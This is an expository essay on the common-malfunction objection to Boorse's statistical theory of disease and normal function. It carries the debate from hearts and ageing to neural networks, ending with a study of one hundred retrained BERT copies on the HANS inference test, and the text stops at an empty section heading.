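# The common-malfunction objection to statistical accounts of normal function in neural networks

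## What a statistical theory of malfunction says, and why common flaws trouble it

According to a statistical theory of function, a part of a living thing or machine malfunctions when it works markedly worse than is typical of its kind. The best-known version is the philosopher Christopher Boorse's definition of disease in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). The common-malfunction objection is that such a theory cannot count a flaw as a malfunction if nearly every member of the kind has it, because the flaw is then typical. Philosophers have mostly debated this objection over human and animal bodies. It also bears on artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind chatbots and image recognition, because engineers often judge one network by comparing it with others, and networks built and trained in the same way tend to share faults.

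### The definition, with the heart as its example

Boorse set out to define disease in terms that a biologist could apply without judging which conditions are bad for people. He takes the word in the broad medical sense, which covers broken bones and birth defects as well as infections, so his definition is in effect an account of bodily malfunction in general. It has four parts:

1. The reference class, the population whose typical performance sets the standard, is a natural class of organisms that share a functional design. In practice this means one age group of one sex of one species.
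2. A normal function of a part is the contribution that the part typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. Health is normal functional ability: every internal part stands ready to perform its normal functions, when the occasion comes, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

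The reference class for a seventy-year-old man's heart is other men of about his age. Boorse draws the class this narrowly because bodies function differently at different ages. Inability to walk, for example, is a sign of ill health in an adult but not in an infant.

A heart pumps blood, makes a noise, gives off heat and burns sugar, but only the pumping is its function. Boorse defines a function as a contribution to a goal. He treats an organism as a hierarchy of means and ends, in which cells make compounds that let muscles contract, muscles build nests or catch prey, and these activities serve survival and reproduction. Pumping contributes to survival and reproduction, while the noise does not. The contribution also has to be typical. If a squirrel escaped being run over by a car because its tail caught in a crack, protection against cars would still not be a function of squirrels' tails.

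Efficiency is how well a part performs its function, on a scale that allows comparison across the class. Doctors measure the heart's efficiency by its ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pushes out at each beat. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, describes a seventy-year-old, Mr Smith, whose ejection fraction settled at around 50 per cent after a heart attack, below the average of 60 but still in the normal range. Then it dropped to 20, fluid began to leak from the veins in his lungs, and his doctors diagnosed heart failure. On Boorse's definition, the heart is diseased at 20 per cent because so few men of seventy have an ejection fraction that low.

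Normal efficiency lies "within or above" some central region of the population's distribution. Without "or above", the definition would count a long-distance runner's exceptional heart as an illness. Rarity alone does not make a trait a defect, since red hair is uncommon but healthy. An overactive thyroid gland does count as defective, because the gland's function is to secrete the right amount of hormone for the body's needs, not as much as possible. Boorse concedes that how far below average a part must fall to count as diseased is a matter of convention. He thinks the choice seldom matters in medicine, where most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. It matters more when the population is small, as it often is with networks. The statistical criterion is the rule that a part malfunctions when its efficiency falls below a cut-off drawn from its reference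 class.

One reason to take the standard from the population is that it separates limits from defects. People cannot regrow a severed limb, make their own vitamin C or see in the dark like a cat. These abilities would be useful, but nobody is ill for lacking them, because people typically lack them. A theory that measured bodies against the best imaginable performance would count everyone as diseased. People do typically make insulin, and someone who cannot has diabetes. Boorse observes that if humans were one of the species that regrow limbs, a person who could not would count as diseased.

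The account's verdicts also don't depend on what anyone wants. Cowpox is a disease even though it could save a life during a smallpox epidemic, and calling a condition a disease does not settle whether a doctor should treat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Medicine* ranks a later revision of the account as the most influential of those that define disease by biology alone. The revision has drawn many critics, a good number of whom deny that disease can be defined without appealing to values.

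### The objection

Under a statistical theory, a part malfunctions only if it falls short of what is typical of its reference class. A flaw shared by nearly every member of the class is typical, so under this theory it is not a malfunction.

Each step comes straight from the definition, so better measurement does not help. A larger sample would only confirm how common the flaw is. Suppose that, over some decades, the hearts of nearly all men of seventy weakened until they pumped out only 20 per cent of their blood with each beat. The men would be as short of breath as Mr Smith, but the average would be 20 per cent, so a doctor who applied the definition would find their hearts normal. The doctor would also have to find Mr Smith's heart normal, although it had not changed.

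A flaw can cause trouble for the theory long before it is nearly universal. If only the lowest few per cent of a population fall below the cut-off for disease, a condition that 10 or 20 per cent have cannot count as a disease. Schwartz points out that this would hold even if all those people suffered exactly as Mr Smith does. He calls this the problem of common disease, and distinguishes it from an older and more drastic objection that other philosophers had made against Boorse, about parts that stop doing their job altogether. The function of the lens in the eye is to focus light on the retina. Boorse explains that this remains true although some people have cataracts, because the claim is about what lenses typically do. But if almost every lens clouded over, focusing light would no longer be a typical contribution of lenses. By the letter of the definition, it would then no longer be their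 function, and a clouded lens would not be malfunctioning by failing to do it.

A common flaw can fail to count as a malfunction in two ways. If a part works badly throughout the population, the cut-off for malfunction falls too, and if the part never does a particular job in that population, the theory doesn't count that job as one of its functions. Boorse knew that medicine counts some near-universal conditions, such as tooth decay, as diseases, and he amended his definition to include some of them.

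However, anyone who raises this objection needs a standard other than what is typical for calling a universal condition a flaw. Otherwise, by the same reasoning, our poor night vision would be a disease that everyone has. Philosophers have worked out one such standard for organisms in detail, and our everyday dealings with machines provide another.

### Selection and specification as standards

On the selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that kind in the past. Neander defended this view in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), shortly after Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defended a broader historical definition that also covers learned behaviour, words and tools. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants. That history makes pumping their function,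 whatever hearts now do. According to the philosopher Garson, history alone determines a part's function, so its present state affects only whether it can perform that function. Every living member of a species could therefore have a part that cannot perform its function. Millikan gives the example of mating displays, whose function is to attract a mate even though the typical display may well attract nobody.

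She also has a good argument against reading "normal" as "average", though it concerns the conditions an animal lives in rather than how well its parts work. If normal conditions for a mouse were the average conditions of mice, then tossing every mouse but one into outer space would change what is normal for the one left behind. This is absurd in the same way as Mr Smith recovering because other men got worse.

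One drawback of the account is that it gives no function to anything without the right history. Millikan accepts that if a chance collision of molecules produced an exact double of a person, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood. The account is also much better at identifying what a part is for than how well the part must work to count as normal. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants of a trait whose bearers can expect 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours each variant over those with fewer expected offspring, so being favoured by selection does not separate normal variants from defective ones. Griffiths and Matthewson, in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, accept that the boundaries are vague, deny that this makes them unprincipled, and argue that the selected-effects account serves medicine better than Boorse's does.

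Because machines have makers, they can be judged by a specification standard, a norm based on what a thing's makers or users said it should do. Schwartz's example is his own laser printer, a cheap model for home offices. It is slower and prints less sharply than many printers on the market, but it is in perfect working order because it does what its makers planned. He imagines that units of the same model leave the factory printing anywhere from eight to twelve pages a minute. Which of those speeds are normal depends on the manufacturer's specifications, the promises in the advertising and what buyers generally understand they are getting, not on how the other printers perform. If a fault on the assembly line slowed every unit to three pages a minute when the box promised eight, every unit would be defective, even though that speed was typical of the model.

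Schwartz uses the example of a printer to show that organisms, and so organs like the heart, have no written specification. Because people can write one for a neural network, critics of the statistical criterion have a standard for judging malfunction in networks that they never had in medicine.

### From hearts to networks

A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations that depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, scores the output with a number called the loss, which is high when the output is far from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. A language model is a network that continues a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices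 of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so runs that differ only in seed give different networks. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network at one point in its training.

Boorse wrote about organisms, not software, so applying his definition to networks is an analogy. Its strength depends on how well the biological terms match their counterparts in networks.

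The part may be a neuron, which is one of the network's small computing units, or an attention head, which brings information from other words in the text to bear on the current one. It may also be a learned ability that draws on many components, such as adding numbers. Neurons are harder to compare across networks than hearts are across people. Everyone has a heart, in the chest, but two networks trained from different random seeds may do the same work with different units. An engineer could also reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. Abilities are easier to compare, since researchers can give every network the same test and use the score as the measure of efficiency.

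An engineer can choose as the reference class models of similar size from several developers, copies that differ only in seed, or the checkpoints of a single run. Checkpoints are a fair counterpart to Boorse's age groups, since an early checkpoint does not malfunction because it cannot yet add, any more than an infant does because it cannot walk. But physicians can start from a biological species, while engineers have no equivalent class to start from. Even for people the choice is contested: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elselijn Kingma has argued that Boorse's reference classes cannot be established without value judgements. The difficulty is plainer with networks. Suppose a fault appears in every copy of one developer's model, whatever the seed, and in no other developer's model. It is normal among the copies but may be a malfunction among all models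 on the market. The choice of class therefore partly determines the verdict, and no choice will reveal a fault that all models share.

Boorse's theory also requires a system to have a goal, and he reserves that word for systems that adjust their behaviour so as to keep arriving at the same result. Training fits that description well enough, since it moves towards lower loss from almost any starting point. A finished network, whose weights no longer change, fits it less well. *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) avoids the question by defining a function more loosely, as a typical way that items of a type contribute to some activity of the system that contains them. On that definition, a neuron can have a function whether or not the network has a goal. But the definition still depends on what is typical, so the common-malfunction objection applies to it too.

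A part of a network can contribute to at least two goals, low training loss and the use people intend for the network, and the same part can help with one while hindering the other. Suppose a language model learns from a large body of e-mail full of spelling mistakes. A component that predicts the usual mistakes lowers the loss, because the mistakes really are what comes next. If a company then uses the model to draft letters, the same component makes the letters worse. Relative to low loss, the component performs its function efficiently, and a copy of the model in which it failed would have a malfunction, yet that copy would be better for drafting letters. Boorse met a milder form of this problem in biology, where geneticists and ecologists may refer functions to different goals. He allowed that the biologist's interests have to decide between the goals, but held that once someone has fixed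 the goal, what contributes to it is a plain matter of fact. That seems right for networks too, but the engineer still has to state the goal before calling anything a malfunction.

The objection applies to neural networks in the same way. Suppose an engineer trains fifty language models that differ only in seed and tests each on adding four-digit numbers. On a statistical account, a model that gets 30 per cent of the sums right malfunctions if the other forty-nine get about 90 per cent, but not if they also get 30 per cent.

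The selected-effects account might be able to count a common flaw as a malfunction where the statistical account cannot. Garson has argued that selection can create functions without reproduction, as when some neurons in a brain outlast others because of what they do, or an infant keeps using the cry that brings its father. Training looks similar, in that it preserves whatever lowered the loss. But the match is uncertain, since training adjusts one set of weights and does not choose among rivals, and Garson requires a population, to rule out cases like hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach. If the match is good enough, a part's function is whatever training rewarded it for, and fifty networks that all fail to do the rewarded thing on new examples all malfunction. But the component that reproduces spelling mistakes was doing exactly what lowered the loss, so even if all fifty networks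 have it, none of them malfunctions on this account.

The specification standard handles that case easily if somebody wrote the specification. A developer can specify that a model should add and spell correctly, and a model that does neither fails to meet the specification, however other models perform. Nobody writes a specification for a single neuron in the tenth layer. The neuron acquired whatever role it has through training, and developers discover that role, if at all, by studying the finished network. An engineer who wants to know whether the neuron works as it should has little to compare it with except its counterparts in other networks.

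## Tooth decay and hardened arteries: the objection in medicine

Boorse raised the problem of universal disease against his own definition. His 1977 paper lists four conditions that medicine counts as diseases although they are typical of a whole population or of one sex or age group: tooth decay, lung irritation, enlargement of the prostate in old men, and atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty plaques in the artery walls. He treats the definition as a theory of how medicine uses the word "disease" and checks it against medical reference works, so a condition that doctors call a disease but the definition excludes is evidence against it.

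Boorse argued that his definition already covered tooth decay and arterial plaques, because they occur in different places in different people. He thought that only conditions spread evenly through an organ fell outside it. The list is easy to misread as four counterexamples that he conceded. Even Hausman (2014), a sympathetic reader, gives tooth decay in *Health and Functional Efficiency* as an example of the statistically normal diseases that Boorse treats as exceptions.

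### Damage in different places

Boorse applies his standard of typical efficiency to each spot in the body separately, because he wants small, local damage to count as disease even when it doesn't affect the person as a whole. One of his examples is vitiligo, in which patches of skin lose their pigment. Pigment absorbs ultraviolet light, so a pale patch fails to do what skin in that place typically does.

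Suppose that everybody had a few patches of vitiligo, scattered at random. At any given spot, most people's skin would still have its pigment, so each pale patch would fall below the norm for its spot. According to the location reply, a disease that everyone has is likewise abnormal if it occurs in a different place in each person. Boorse describes tooth decay as "vitiligo of the teeth" and suggests that plaques may be the same thing in the arteries. A decayed upper left molar is abnormal because most people's upper left molars are sound, even if nearly all of those people have a decayed tooth somewhere else.

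Suppose each of a person's 28 teeth had a one in ten chance of decay, independently of the others. The chance of having no decayed teeth would be 0.9^28, or about 5 per cent, so about 95 per cent of people would have tooth decay. Yet at each position in the mouth, nine teeth in ten would be sound. The definition compares teeth with teeth, and decay can be rare among teeth even when nearly everyone has some.

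The reply fails if the damage is heavy. If each tooth had a six in ten chance of decay, most upper left molars would be decayed, and a decayed one would be typical. The reply also fails if the damage tends to occur in the same place in different people, and Boorse makes an explicit exception for any spot that is typically decayed or blocked. That exception may matter, since decay favours the grooves of the back teeth and plaques tend to form where arteries branch. Whether the reply works for the most common decay depends on how many people have it in those same grooves.

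The location reply also doesn't help with lungs that polluted air has irritated all over, or with arteries that thicken evenly after a certain age, because every part is then no worse than the same part in other people. Boorse called the reply "if not sophistical, inadequate" as an explanation of why medicine accepts universal diseases.

### Damage from outside

Boorse therefore added an environment clause to the definition, which also counts as a disease any limitation that environmental agents cause in an ability. The clause sets no statistical condition, so irritated lungs are diseased however many people have them, and it provides another explanation of why tooth decay counts as a disease. Boorse defends it as an extension of the idea that what is normal for an organism lies in the nature of its species. On this view, an account of how human lungs are built should leave out the effects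 of smoke and include only the defects that come from the lungs themselves.

The clause makes the theory less purely statistical, because whether a universal condition counts as a disease now depends on its cause rather than on a comparison with other people. Boorse introduced the clause as more speculative than the rest of his account, and he admits that the difference between outside and inside causes is one of degree. Type II diabetes, for instance, depends on both diet and inheritance, and the clause does not specify how much of the cause must be dietary.

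Schwartz adds that many common diseases have no clear environmental cause. Alzheimer's disease affects about 16 per cent of people over 85. Serious urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate affects more than 17 per cent of men over 70 on strict definitions, and up to 28 per cent on looser ones. More than 30 per cent of dogs in some breeds have hip dysplasia, a serious malformation of the hip joint. A cut-off that counts only the lowest few per cent as diseased misses many of these cases, and the environment clause does not count them as diseased either.

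Schwartz also notes that the clause does not cover cases where a part stops doing its job altogether in nearly everyone. The clause applies only to limitations on a functional ability, and if a toxin clouded nearly every human lens, focusing light would no longer count as a functional ability. Boorse would need some other reason to say that lenses are still for focusing light before the clause could apply. According to Schwartz, in 2002 Boorse discussed dropping the clause because of the various challenges to it.

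The clause also implies, as Boorse says, that there cannot be a universal genetic disease. If everyone has a limitation with an internal cause, it is part of how the species is built. This seems right for our inability to make vitamin C, but it is harder to accept for a mutation that spread through the whole species over a few centuries and left everyone with a weak heart.

### Comparing the living with the dead

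Boorse's 1977 paper contains the beginnings of an answer to that case, though his topic was why medicine does not call people diseased for lacking a new advantage that evolution has only begun to spread. Diseases, he wrote, are failures to get as far as the rest of the species has been "for millennia". Taken literally, this means that the reference class includes past generations. The longer-window reply is to judge the present population by one that stretches further back in time.

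For most traits the longer window makes no difference because, as Boorse points out, selection keeps removing departures from biological designs, so they hardly change except on evolutionary time scales. The window matters when something has recently gone wrong with everyone. Neander and other defenders of the selected-effects account had raised this case against him, asking how a part could keep its function through an epidemic that left almost no example of it working. With a longer window, the many generations with clear lenses outnumber the few with cloudy ones, so focusing light is still what lenses typically do.

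The length of the window needed depends on the cut-off. If a reference class has equal numbers of people from each of the last thousand years, and a fault has been universal for the last hundred, one member in ten has the fault. That is few enough for the part to still count as having its function. But if only the lowest 2 per cent count as diseased, one in ten is too many, and the window would have to cover five thousand years. It would have to be even longer in practice, because the population has grown and recent people make up more of the class. The window has to keep growing as the fault gets older, and no window is long enough for a fault as old as the species.

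A longer window can also make the problem worse. Griffiths and Matthewson give the example of body lice, a disease that almost everyone had in the fairly recent past. Extending the window further back adds more people with lice to the reference class. The environment clause is a better answer in this case, because lice come from outside the body.

There is no obvious principle for choosing the length of the window, but the selected-effects account has a similar problem. Boorse gives the example of pale moths in a wood where industrial soot has blackened the trees, so the moths no longer match the bark. He asks how long it takes for camouflage to stop being the function of their pale colour. Griffiths and Matthewson accept a vague boundary here, so a defender of the longer window can accept one too.

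### Old age

Including earlier generations in the comparison does not help with conditions of old age that have internal causes, because old men's arteries have presumably always tended to thicken. The difficulty arises because Boorse compares people only with others of their own age.

In 1977 he could not explain why medicine sometimes treats the declines of old age as diseases, rather than always treating old age as a stage of life with its own norms. Many of these declines are limitations that medicine considers normal in a child. He thought that if no better theory turned up, it would be reasonable to conclude that ageing does not fit the traditional medical idea of disease.

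By 2002 Boorse was firmer. Griffiths and Matthewson quote him as writing that medicine is wrong, and that "what is pathological is only age-excessive atherosclerosis, premature prostate cancer, and so on". On this view, an eighty-year-old man whose arteries are as hard as those of most men his age has no arterial disease, but a fifty-year-old man with the same arteries does. This is consistent, but Boorse loses some of his evidence, because in 1977 he treated doctors' judgements as the facts his theory had to explain, and here he corrects them to keep the theory.

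Griffiths and Matthewson accept that a philosophical account may overrule some ordinary judgements if it has a good reason. They doubt that Boorse has one in the case of osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage in a joint wears away until bone rubs on bone. If most people of eighty have it, Boorse has to call it normal, yet it is a clear case of disease that can cause severe pain and leave people unable to move about. Boorse has a partial defence, since his account allows doctors to treat conditions that are not diseases. They prescribe contraceptives to healthy people, and they could treat normal arthritis too. Patients could therefore still get treatment, but it is still odd to call their arthritis normal.

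In 2014 Boorse considered another solution, making young adults the standard for all adults. An arthritic joint at eighty would then be diseased because it works much worse than a joint at twenty-five, however common such joints are at that age. Griffiths and Matthewson object that the only reason for the change is that it rescues some intuitions, and that it would make much of normal childhood and normal ageing into disease. The objection about childhood fails because Boorse's suggestion covers only adults, but the one about ageing is good. A healthy woman of sixty no longer ovulates, which is a serious loss of function by the standard of a woman of twenty-five. Yet medicine treats menopause at around fifty as normal and calls it premature ovarian failure only when it comes much earlier.

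Medical practice does not settle the matter, because doctors compare older patients sometimes with young adults and sometimes with people their own age. *Boundaries of Disease*, an article on the line between risk and illness, includes osteoporosis, which doctors define by comparing older women's bones with the average for young women. But Schwartz notes that the same cardiac ejection fraction may be normal at eighty and abnormal at twenty. A theory with a single rule for age will therefore disagree with doctors about either bones or hearts.

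### Schwartz adds consequences

Most of Boorse's replies concern conditions that nearly everyone has. Schwartz thinks conditions that a large minority has are more pressing, and he knew of no actual disease that was universal. Some of these conditions have since come to affect a majority. *Boundaries of Disease* puts obesity at 42 per cent and overweight at 32 per cent, or 74 per cent together, though doctors do not always regard overweight as a disease.

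Schwartz also describes the opposite problem, in which a statistical rule classes healthy people as diseased. If every man of twenty had an ejection fraction between 50 and 70 per cent, none would have heart failure, but a rule that always counts the lowest 1 or 2 per cent as diseased would still class some of their hearts that way. He concludes that rarity cannot be the only consideration, and proposes to weigh it together with the harm that a given level of functioning does. The cut-off moves up if the consequences are severe, so that more people count as having a dysfunction, and moves down if there are none, perhaps so far that nobody does.

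Schwartz illustrates this with two imaginary brain areas that help to coordinate movement. Everyone loses cells from both areas with age. Among men of seventy, the lowest 30 per cent for the first area have the symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease, but only the lowest 2 per cent for the second area do. A rule based on rarity would draw the line at the same percentile for both areas. Schwartz thinks, plausibly, that doctors who traced the symptoms to their causes would call the first area dysfunctional in 30 per cent of the men and the second in only 2 per cent.

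Schwartz counts an effect as a bad consequence if it significantly reduces the ability to carry out some activity that is standard in the species and has been for a long time. Seeing is such an activity, so blindness is a bad consequence even for someone who has adapted to it perfectly. He does not include everything a person dislikes, because a vain man might mind having an ejection fraction of 50. He also does not limit bad consequences to effects on survival and reproduction, because a blind person in a supportive society may live as long and have as many children as anyone else.

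Griffiths and Matthewson find this surprising. They say that Schwartz's account no longer uses statistics, and that he has reinvented the selected-effects view by adding that natural selection will usually have acted on these long-standing activities. The first charge goes too far, because Schwartz gives different verdicts on two cases that differ only in frequency. In both, liver cells lose the ability to break down a certain poison, without any effect on the liver as a whole. If this typically happens to a few cells in everyone, he sees little reason to call it a dysfunction, but if it happens in only 2 per cent of people, he does.

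The second charge is closer to the truth, but Schwartz's test is how long an activity has been standard, and he leaves open whether selection must always have acted on it. His proposal therefore looks more like the longer-window reply, except that Boorse's remark about millennia concerned how well people function, while Schwartz uses the distant past to decide which activities matter. His account faces the same question of how long is long enough. He also admits that it gives no formula for weighing harm against rarity.

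### Kraemer and the limits of a range

Kraemer (2013), in *Statistical Theories of Functions and the Problem of Epidemic Disease*, stays closer to statistics. He offers a revised theory that he says can deal with both epidemic and universal disease. Part of the theory is that a trait keeps its function even if a whole generation never meets the circumstances in which it does its work, as long as it would typically have done that work had they arisen. For example, clotting would still be a function of blood in a generation in which nobody was wounded.

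This accounts for idle functions, but an epidemic can take away the ability itself. If a disease clouded nearly every lens, most lenses would fail to focus the light that reached them. The theory can classify those lenses as defective only if its standard of comparison is something better.

Kraemer defines the normal range of a trait as everything within two standard deviations of the average effect in its reference class, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely the values spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3 per cent of members fall below that range. Other distributions allow more, but by Cantelli's inequality no more than one member in five can be two or more standard deviations below the average. The 16 per cent of very old people with Alzheimer's could therefore all fall outside the normal range, if everyone else's minds worked about equally well. But in a dog breed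 where 30 per cent have bad hips, some of the bad hips would have to fall within it.

With such a range, everyone sick in an epidemic can fall below normal only if the reference class includes enough individuals from outside the epidemic, such as members of earlier generations. On the same simple assumptions as before, the window would need to be at least five times as long as the epidemic has lasted, much less than the fifty times that a 2 per cent cut-off requires. Extending the window does not help if the fault has always been present.

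### Hausman and the distance from the middle

Hausman thinks that Schwartz misreads Boorse as marking off some small share of the population and counting everyone in it as diseased. As Hausman reads Boorse, statistics only identify the median, the level that half the population reaches, and a part is diseased if it works much worse than that, however many people are affected. Suppose that 20 per cent of seventy-year-old men had an ejection fraction of 20 per cent and the rest had healthy hearts. The median would barely move, and the failing hearts would still be far below it.

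This deals with diseases that a large minority has, but it requires a way to measure "much worse". Hausman defines efficiency without reference to how common a state is. One state of a part is more efficient than another if it makes the system containing the part more likely to achieve its goal, given that the other parts are working adequately. An overactive thyroid causes weight loss and muscle weakness whether one person has it or everybody does. Someone who can walk for miles on a stiff hip has a healthier hip than someone who has to stop after two blocks, and we can know this without deciding which of the hips is diseased. Hausman thinks these comparisons matter much more than the line between health and disease, although people need such a line for practical purposes such as disability payments.

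If more than half the population has the disease, the median falls too. Hausman's first remedy is to take the median from a benchmark environment, one that is widespread, long-lasting and stable, and in which the species has been able to thrive. Rickets would be normal by the local median in a place where everyone lacked vitamin D, but a doctor should compare people there with people in a benchmark environment. This covers harm from something missing, which fits awkwardly under Boorse's clause about environmental agents. Kingma has argued against a related proposal of Hausman's, which compares an organism with the whole reference class instead of with organisms in similar circumstances. She thinks it cannot accommodate ordinary processes such as sleep and reproductive processes.

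Hausman's second remedy departs from Boorse by denying that the median is always the standard, even in a benchmark environment. Where the best possible state is easy to attain, as with teeth without any decay, it is the healthy one even if few people are in it. A state that seriously threatens the body's goals, such as severe diarrhoea or paralysis, is a disease however many people have it, so long as better states are readily attainable. The median decides only the cases in between. Boorse once asked why, apart from how common they are, we should call 20–20 vision healthy and 20–50 vision defective instead of calling both defective compared with an eagle's. The median seems the only sensible standard for eyesight, but for teeth the absence of decay is a better one.

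With these changes, a disease can affect nearly everyone and still be a disease. It cannot affect everyone at all times and in every environment, because nothing would then show that a better state was attainable. The definition of efficiency is also circular, as Hausman acknowledges. To judge one part's efficiency, a doctor has to assume that the other parts are working adequately, but doctors judge whether those parts are adequate by their efficiency. Doctors start by assuming that whatever is statistically normal is adequate, and correct the assumption later if they have to. This starting assumption is most likely to hide faults that everyone shares.

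### Selection and the ageing body

Griffiths and Matthewson would give up the statistical standard altogether. They argue that type II diabetes would still be a malfunction on the selected-effects account even if it became typical, because the systems that regulate blood sugar would still have the function for which selection maintained them. They think the account does best with old age, where Boorse has the most trouble.

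Griffiths and Matthewson compare two changes that happen to most people in an East Asian population. Nearly all two-year-olds can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but most twenty-year-olds cannot. Few twenty-year-olds have osteoarthritis, but almost all eighty-year-olds do. Under a theory that compares people with others of their own age, both changes count as normal. Griffiths and Matthewson call only the first one normal, because selection favoured mammals that saved resources by no longer making the enzyme for digesting milk after weaning. In northern Europe, where adults came to depend on milk, selection favoured people who kept making the enzyme, so losing it there is a dysfunction.

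Arthritis is different, because selection never favoured stiff, painful joints in old people. Biologists explain such decline in other ways, for example by genes that help the young and harm the old. These genes can spread because young animals have more of their reproduction ahead of them. The stiff joint is a side effect, and an old person would be better off with a young person's joint. So osteoarthritis is a dysfunction however common it becomes, while the menopause may not be, if it evolved because grandmothers who stopped having children helped to raise their grandchildren.

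This is the most convincing treatment of old age, but it has difficulties. To answer Boorse on another point, Griffiths and Matthewson say that mental ability at eight and at fourteen are separate traits, each with its own selection pressures. If so, a knee at eighty may also be a separate trait, and selection on it must have been weak, since few of our ancestors had children at that age. Their account requires the knee to keep the function it had at twenty. They think it does because stiffening is always a disadvantage, but whether that is enough depends on how a biologist divides a life into traits. The account also depends on facts about the past that may be hard to establish. For example, its classification of the menopause will change if the grandmother hypothesis turns out to be false.

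### Three ways for every heart to fail

The remaining differences are clearest in a case from the previous section, in which nearly all men of seventy have hearts that pump out only 20 per cent of their blood at each beat. The location reply does not help here, because each man has one heart, in the same place. The replies available to Boorse depend on how the hearts became weak.

If the cause is polluted air, the environment clause classes them as diseased, provided he accepts a rule about causes in a statistical theory. If the cause is a mutation that spread over the last two centuries, the clause does not apply, but comparing them with a population sampled over a longer period would still class them as diseased. The length of that period is arbitrary, however, and the classification will change if the mutation lasts long enough.

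If men of seventy have always had such hearts, neither reply applies. Boorse could call the hearts diseased by comparing them with those of young men, but he would then have to count most of the changes that come with age as disease. Hausman would need evidence that a man of seventy could readily have a better heart. Schwartz could point to activities such as walking uphill, but only if the standard is what the species does, not what men of seventy do. Griffiths and Matthewson can say that the hearts fail to do what selection maintained hearts to do, if they are right that an old heart has the same function as a young one.

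A theory that compares people only with others of the same age has to call these hearts normal. Boorse had in effect accepted this in 1977, when he ruled out universal genetic disease. The verdict is less bad than it sounds, because a doctor can still treat the men's breathlessness. It also follows from the same rule by which being unable to regrow a lost arm is not a disease.

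## One hundred retrained copies of one language model

An engineer can retrain a neural network from the start and see whether the same faults return, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained one hundred copies of BERT that differed only in seed. BERT is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018 and originally trained to fill in words missing from ordinary text. The hundred copies scored almost the same on the standard test of the task they had learned. On a test of simple grammar, most scored below chance, and on one kind of sentence no copy got more than 4 per cent right.

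BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026, and larger models have since done much better on these sentences. The case is still a good one for the common-malfunction objection because the reference class is large and the correct answers do not depend on how other models perform.

### The task and the test

The copies learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". They learned it from MNLI, a set of nearly 400,000 labelled sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write.

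A model can do well on MNLI by following a crude rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and did not in 261, so a model that always answered "implied" would be right on 89 per cent of these pairs. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a second crude rule about the word "not" would handle those.

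They built the HANS test to catch models that rely on such rules. It has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every hypothesis reuses the words of its premise. Half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that guessed at random or always answered "implied" would score 50 per cent.

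HANS is not unreasonably hard. Three linguists who had not seen it before got 97 per cent of a sample right. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76 per cent, and they did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so the shared-word rule does not explain their mistakes. BERT and three networks of quite different design were nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but mostly scored under 10 per cent when it gave the wrong one. However, the networks' results came from single training runs, which cannot show whether a failure is typical of BERT or caused by an unlucky random seed.

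### What the copies had in common

All hundred copies started from the same BERT weights. The seed determined only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers. On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

On HANS, the copies still did very well on pairs where the shared-word rule gives the right answer. The table shows their percentage scores on five kinds of pair where the rule is wrong. The last column is the mean minus two standard deviations.

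| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 | −15 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 | 5 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 | 5 |
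| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

HANS also has pairs in which the hypothesis is a string of consecutive words from the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". On the pairs of this kind where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, the copies averaged 5 per cent accuracy and the best reached 14 per cent.

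McCoy and colleagues were mainly interested in the variation among copies. One copy can get two-thirds of the subject-object swaps right while another gets none, although their MNLI scores are nearly the same. They conjecture that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a copy ends up with. They recommend that researchers test several training runs before drawing conclusions about a design. This is good advice, but the low averages matter more for the statistical criterion.

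Suppose an engineer counts a copy as malfunctioning when it scores more than two standard deviations below the mean, as Kraemer's normal range would suggest. The cut-off for subject-object swaps is then −15 per cent. No copy can score below zero, so even the copy that got every swap wrong counts as normal. The cut-off for passives is also below zero.

The rule also treats identical scores differently. At least one copy got only 4 per cent on the sentences about the tourist and the manager. On the published figures, which are rounded, that score is just below the cut-off, so the copy counts as malfunctioning under the rule. On passives, 4 per cent was the best score of all hundred copies, so it does not count as a malfunction.

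### Boorse's replies applied to the copies

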